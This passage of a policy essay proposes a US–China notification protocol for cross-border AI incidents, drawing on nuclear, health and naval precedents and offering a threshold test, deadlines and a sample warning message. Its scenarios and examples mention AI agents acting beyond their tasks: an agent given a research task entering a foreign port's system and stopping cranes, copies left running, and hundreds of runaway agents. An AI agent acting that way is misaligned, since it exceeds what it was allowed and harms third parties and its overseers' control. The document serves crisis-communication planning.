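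American experts have suggested a looser start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October where Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before anyone negotiates detailed duties. James Lewis, who arranged the 2011 cyber games, preferred standards, principles and guidelines to arms control, which he thought was the wrong model for now, partly because negotiators lack the data it would need.

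This reverses the pattern in the Green-Land role-play, where the Americans wanted details and the Chinese preferred broad principles. Beijing may really want firm deadlines, particularly after a summer in which the best-known runaway agents were American. Or it may be easier to ask for penalties in a social media post than to accept them in a treaty. An organiser can find out more by giving the Chinese team a late American report and asking what consequence would be fair, then giving the same team a late Chinese report and asking the same question.

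In the port scenario, a copy of the agent runs in a third country, which would also need a warning. But a message to twenty governments will take longer to approve than one to a single duty officer, so the two governments could begin with a bilateral form that other countries can adopt later.

### Older thresholds and current deadlines

Governments have written rules of this kind before. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which Swedish instruments had detected before the Soviet government announced it. They adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. John Warner, who signed it for the United States, was later one of the two senators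 behind the risk reduction centres.

Companies now face reporting deadlines as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report what it defines as critical safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with EU law, sets different deadlines for different harms. China has had general rules on reporting network security incidents since November 2025.

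| Rule | What requires a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Certain diseases, or any event that meets two of four criteria | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Planned activity that endangers ships or aircraft; collisions and other incidents | Usually three to five days' advance notice; no fixed limit after an incident |
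| California's AI act | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes injury, and certain other incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| China's network incident rules | Larger incidents affecting critical information infrastructure | One hour |

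The nuclear convention has the most useful threshold for notification, because it depends on whether an accident could affect another country. The duty to notify can therefore begin before radiation crosses the border. The state must also report the known or assumed cause and keep a contact point open at all hours. But the convention requires notification "forthwith", which gives an embarrassed government room to delay. The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

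The health regulations are easier to apply. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify. The weakness is that the deadline for notifying starts only after the assessment, so a government that assesses an event slowly postpones its own deadline, though a separate rule gives it 48 hours to assess urgent reports. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating the Medicare breach before sending details, which would have postponed the deadline in the same way under a similar AI rule.

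The naval agreement relies more on prevention and habit. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review what went wrong. The agreement also provides for advance notice, and a possible AI equivalent is a warning before a company tests thousands of agents with access to the open internet. Companies would probably resist this, because a rival would learn what they were about to test.

The reporting deadlines for companies are too long for the port case. China's leaders ask for a recommendation ten hours after the cranes stop, but California's ordinary limit is 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. California's law might not require a report at all, because its definition of loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, and nobody at the port gets hurt. Any report would go first to California's Office of Emergency Services,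 which may pass it on to the federal government but does not have to.

In the main scenario, the Chinese port would have an hour to report to its own authorities, so Beijing could know about the damage days before an American company had any legal duty to explain it. Yuyuan Tantian quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney suggesting that California could try cooperation first, since federal action may be slow. A short reporting deadline for cross-border incidents would be a good place to start.

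### The joint record and the shared words

The two co-directors should begin work on the protocol before the players go home. They should record each disagreement between the teams in both languages, giving each team's version without naming any players. One entry might read: "The American team considered the first assurance an honest mistake. The Chinese team considered it a lie." The co-directors should not try to settle these disagreements, because the people drafting the protocol need to know that the same sentence can produce both reactions.

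The joint record can also be used to judge the exercise later. Before play, each side gives the co-directors its own draft of a threshold and a first message. If a clause in the final protocol appears in the joint record but in neither draft, the second and third questions of the four-question test will be much easier to answer than they were for any exercise with Russia or China so far.

The next step is to define terms, and the list should be short because the nuclear powers took so long over their glossary. A notification protocol needs perhaps six terms: AI agent, incident, operator, copy, stopped and loss of control. "Stopped" will probably cause the most trouble. An engineer may use it to mean that the copy on the company's servers has stopped running, while a port manager will take it to mean that the danger has passed. The protocol could avoid this by allowing only two statements,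 "one known copy stopped" and "no other copies found after a search", the second with the time of the search.

### A threshold that a duty officer can apply

A word such as "serious" would leave too much to argue about at two in the morning. A few plain questions would be better, as in the health regulations. The duty officer would start with whether an AI system has probably entered or disrupted a computer system in the other country without permission. If so, three more questions decide how urgent the warning is:

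1. Does the affected system belong to the government or keep an essential service running?
2. Could a copy of the AI system still be active?
3. Has anything physical stopped or broken, or come close to it?

"Don't know" counts as yes. One yes requires a routine notice within 24 hours, and two or more require an urgent message. The rule gives different results for incidents that the exercise players will know, assuming in the first two real cases that the victim was in China:

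| Case | Government or essential system? | Copy active? | Physical effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, when OpenAI's security team recorded it | Yes | No | No | Routine notice |
| Hugging Face attack, while the agents were running | No | Yes | No | Routine notice |
| Port case, when the company sees the alert | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know | Urgent message |
| Misidentified cargo | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No notice |

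Some players will object that 700 runaway agents call for more than a routine notice. They may be right, and the exercise is a good place to argue the point. The rule would also cover many ordinary crimes in which hackers use AI, but the heavy use of the 2016 email link suggests that a routine technical contact could handle them.

The cargo case falls outside the rule because no AI system entered anything Chinese. No government is likely to promise its rival a report on every error in its own intelligence, so such cases would fit better in the military crisis memorandum.

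Nuclear systems need separate treatment. American and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne. That is too little time for a company to report to its government or for a government to approve a message. The same experts want a hotline, but they also want nuclear systems to be off limits and consequential cyberattacks to be under human control, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. For this kind of incident, those two restrictions matter more than the hotline.

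### Deadlines counted back from the decision

Drafters can set the deadlines for an urgent message by working backward from when it is needed, which is hour 10 in the port scenario. The limits below are illustrative, as are the delays they would replace.

| Stage | Slow run (hours) | Proposed limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects its agent's activity | 1 | 1 |
| The company reports to its government | 5 | 2 |
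| The government sends the message | 3 | 1 |
| The other duty officer opens and acknowledges it | 1 | 0.5 |
| The message reaches the port and the military cyber unit | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **5.5** |

The warning would arrive four and a half hours before the decision. If the company took the 24 hours that California allows when lives are in danger, and everyone else met the new limits, the warning would arrive at hour 27.5. A protocol between governments therefore needs to be backed by a domestic rule, or at least a written promise from the main developers.

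The company's time limit for reporting should start when an employee first sees evidence that the agent may have entered a foreign system. This will produce false alarms, and companies will object to that. A second message can withdraw a false alarm, but if most urgent messages turn out to be false, the officers receiving them will stop waking anyone up. The annual review should first check what proportion of urgent messages were false.

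### The first message

Both governments can agree in advance on the fields of the message, as they would for a notice through a nuclear risk reduction centre. In the port case, with everyone just meeting the deadlines above, the American duty officer would send something like this four hours after the cranes stopped:

| Field | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Number and type | US-01. Urgent warning, first report. This is not an exercise. |
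| Time sent | Saturday, 18:00 in Beijing, 06:00 in Washington |
| Event | An AI agent run by an American company entered a computer system at one of your port authorities today without permission. |
| Effects | We do not know whether it has disrupted the port. |
| Assumed cause | The company tells us that it gave the agent a research task and did not instruct it to enter this system. We have not yet verified this. |
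| Is it stopped? | The company stopped one known copy at 15:00 Beijing time. Other copies may be active. |
| What you can check | The agent used the two network addresses attached. That copy should not appear in your records after 15:00. |
| Requests | Please acknowledge this message, preserve the port's records and tell us about any later activity. |
| Next message | By 20:00 Beijing time, even if we have learned nothing new. We may have to correct this report. |

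The message does not deny US government involvement in the incident. A duty officer could not check with every intelligence agency in an hour, and Beijing would expect a denial whether or not it was true. A senior official can give that assurance later, as Richard Armitage did in September 2001. It is more useful for the duty officer to send information the port can compare with its own records.

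Releasing a network address normally requires a named official's approval. The two governments could approve in advance the release of any address that the agent used to enter the other country's system, because the victim's logs should already contain it. Releasing addresses that point to other victims would still require the official's approval.

Promising another message by a fixed time makes it easier to send the first one early and makes a correction look normal. If the first report lists the facts nobody has verified, the Chinese players have less reason to treat the later correction about credentials as proof of lying.

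The acknowledgement can be even shorter: "Received at 18:10. I am passing this on. This reply neither accepts nor disputes the contents." Beijing also needs a form for questions, because the injured government writes first in the mirrored scenario. The possible answers to "Can you stop it?" should include "No, and we do not know who can", because otherwise a duty officer dealing with an open-weight model would have to stay silent or make a false promise.

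### Officers, tests and a second exercise

Each government then names the officers who may send and acknowledge these messages, with deputies for nights and holidays. The officers should have written authority to send the first message without further approval. They also need a list of people to call, including the incident teams at the main AI companies, the network defence agency and the military cyber unit. The list should not end with the two economic ministries leading the AI talks, because they cannot stop an agent or hold back a retaliation.

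A daily test can show that the line works, but not that a warning reaches a port. So about once a month, one side should send an unannounced test, clearly marked as an exercise, which the other has to deliver to a specified local office. Both sides log when the duty officer opens it and when the local office confirms it. The governments need to exchange only the times, not the names of the offices.

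The repeat exercise might take place about six months after the first. The organiser should keep the structure but change the details, perhaps using a railway and a different false accusation, because players who know the story will be faster if they already know where the second copy is. Half the players should be new. A fall from 13 hours to six would be encouraging, but with two runs and a few dozen people, luck or a more alert engineer could still explain much of it.

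At the annual review, officials and duty officers would go through every message, every late reply and every incident that somebody failed to report. They could publish the number of messages and the median time to acknowledge them without publishing the contents. Yuyuan Tantian makes a good case for this kind of record, arguing that without notifications there are no cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

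### The proposed incident dialogue

In a proposal published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren outline a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that could do much of this work. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, establish notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after incidents. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would be added in phases. Existing defence links would handle military AI problems in the physical world.

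The design's advantages are that it gives the protocol a permanent owner, which a single exercise cannot do, and involves companies from the start. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the October event that a structured, continuing dialogue would itself be a meaningful result of the next talks, as would a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, China Daily reported.

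The precedent is less reassuring. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the military maritime talks that began in 1998, and argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some value in them. The two militaries did resume the talks after interruptions, but Beijing cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they had not prevented the long silence after the 2001 collision. The talks are therefore better evidence that a dialogue can resume after a dispute than that it will help during one.

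Separate military and civilian subgroups make sense for drafting rules but are risky for receiving warnings, because in the first hours of the port incident nobody knows which subgroup it belongs to. One duty desk should receive every message and send it to both. The dialogue's four functions do not include joint exercises. The coordinating group could hold one before it adopts any procedure and another after each serious incident.

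### How a protocol fails

A protocol can remain in force long after officials have stopped relying on it. The two governments should agree at the outset on indicators that would show this, and let the duty officers collect the figures for them.

| Failure | Earlier parallel | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too high | Wuhan's hospitals did not report early cases in time | The share of qualifying incidents that the injured government discovers before any warning arrives |
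| Governments use alerts to accuse | Washington's 2016 election warning over a technical cyber link | The ratio of accusations about the other side's systems to warnings about one's own |
| Nobody has authority to answer | The 12-hour wait after the 2001 aircraft collision | The time between the automatic acknowledgement and the first answer with any content |
| A government cuts the channel in a dispute | China's withdrawal from the cyber working group in 2014 | The number of consecutive test messages without a reply |

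A year without a notice would be hard to interpret. It would look suspicious, because AI systems now misbehave hundreds of times a month, but most of those cases are probably trivial or confined to one country. The reviewers should therefore take a sample from public incident lists, apply the threshold to each case, and ask why those that meet it produced no notice.

The channel should allow some accusations, because a government whose port has stopped working needs to ask who is responsible. But if one side sends many accusations and no warnings, or its officials quote private messages at press conferences, the other government's lawyers will want to read every message before their government sends it, and the one-hour limit will be impossible to keep. The protocol could require both sides to keep first reports confidential for a week, although a victim may have to tell its own public sooner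 that an agent is loose.

A fast acknowledgement can hide a lack of authority to act. If the duty officer in Beijing always acknowledges a message within ten minutes but a real answer takes three days, the acknowledgement procedure is working while officials wait for permission to answer. The same would be true in Washington if the duty officer could acknowledge a Chinese message but had to wait for the White House before telephoning an American company. Both governments should report the time to acknowledgement and the time to a real answer separately.

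The fourth failure may be the most likely. The AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If the truce ends badly, one side may suspend the dialogue in protest. The drafters can limit the damage by putting the duty desk in a separate agreement that requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, as the agreement for the risk reduction centres does. Russia's conduct in 2023 shows that a government may stop one kind of notification but keep another that it still finds useful. If test messages continued through a failed trade negotiation, that would be the first good evidence that the two sides found the AI channel useful too.
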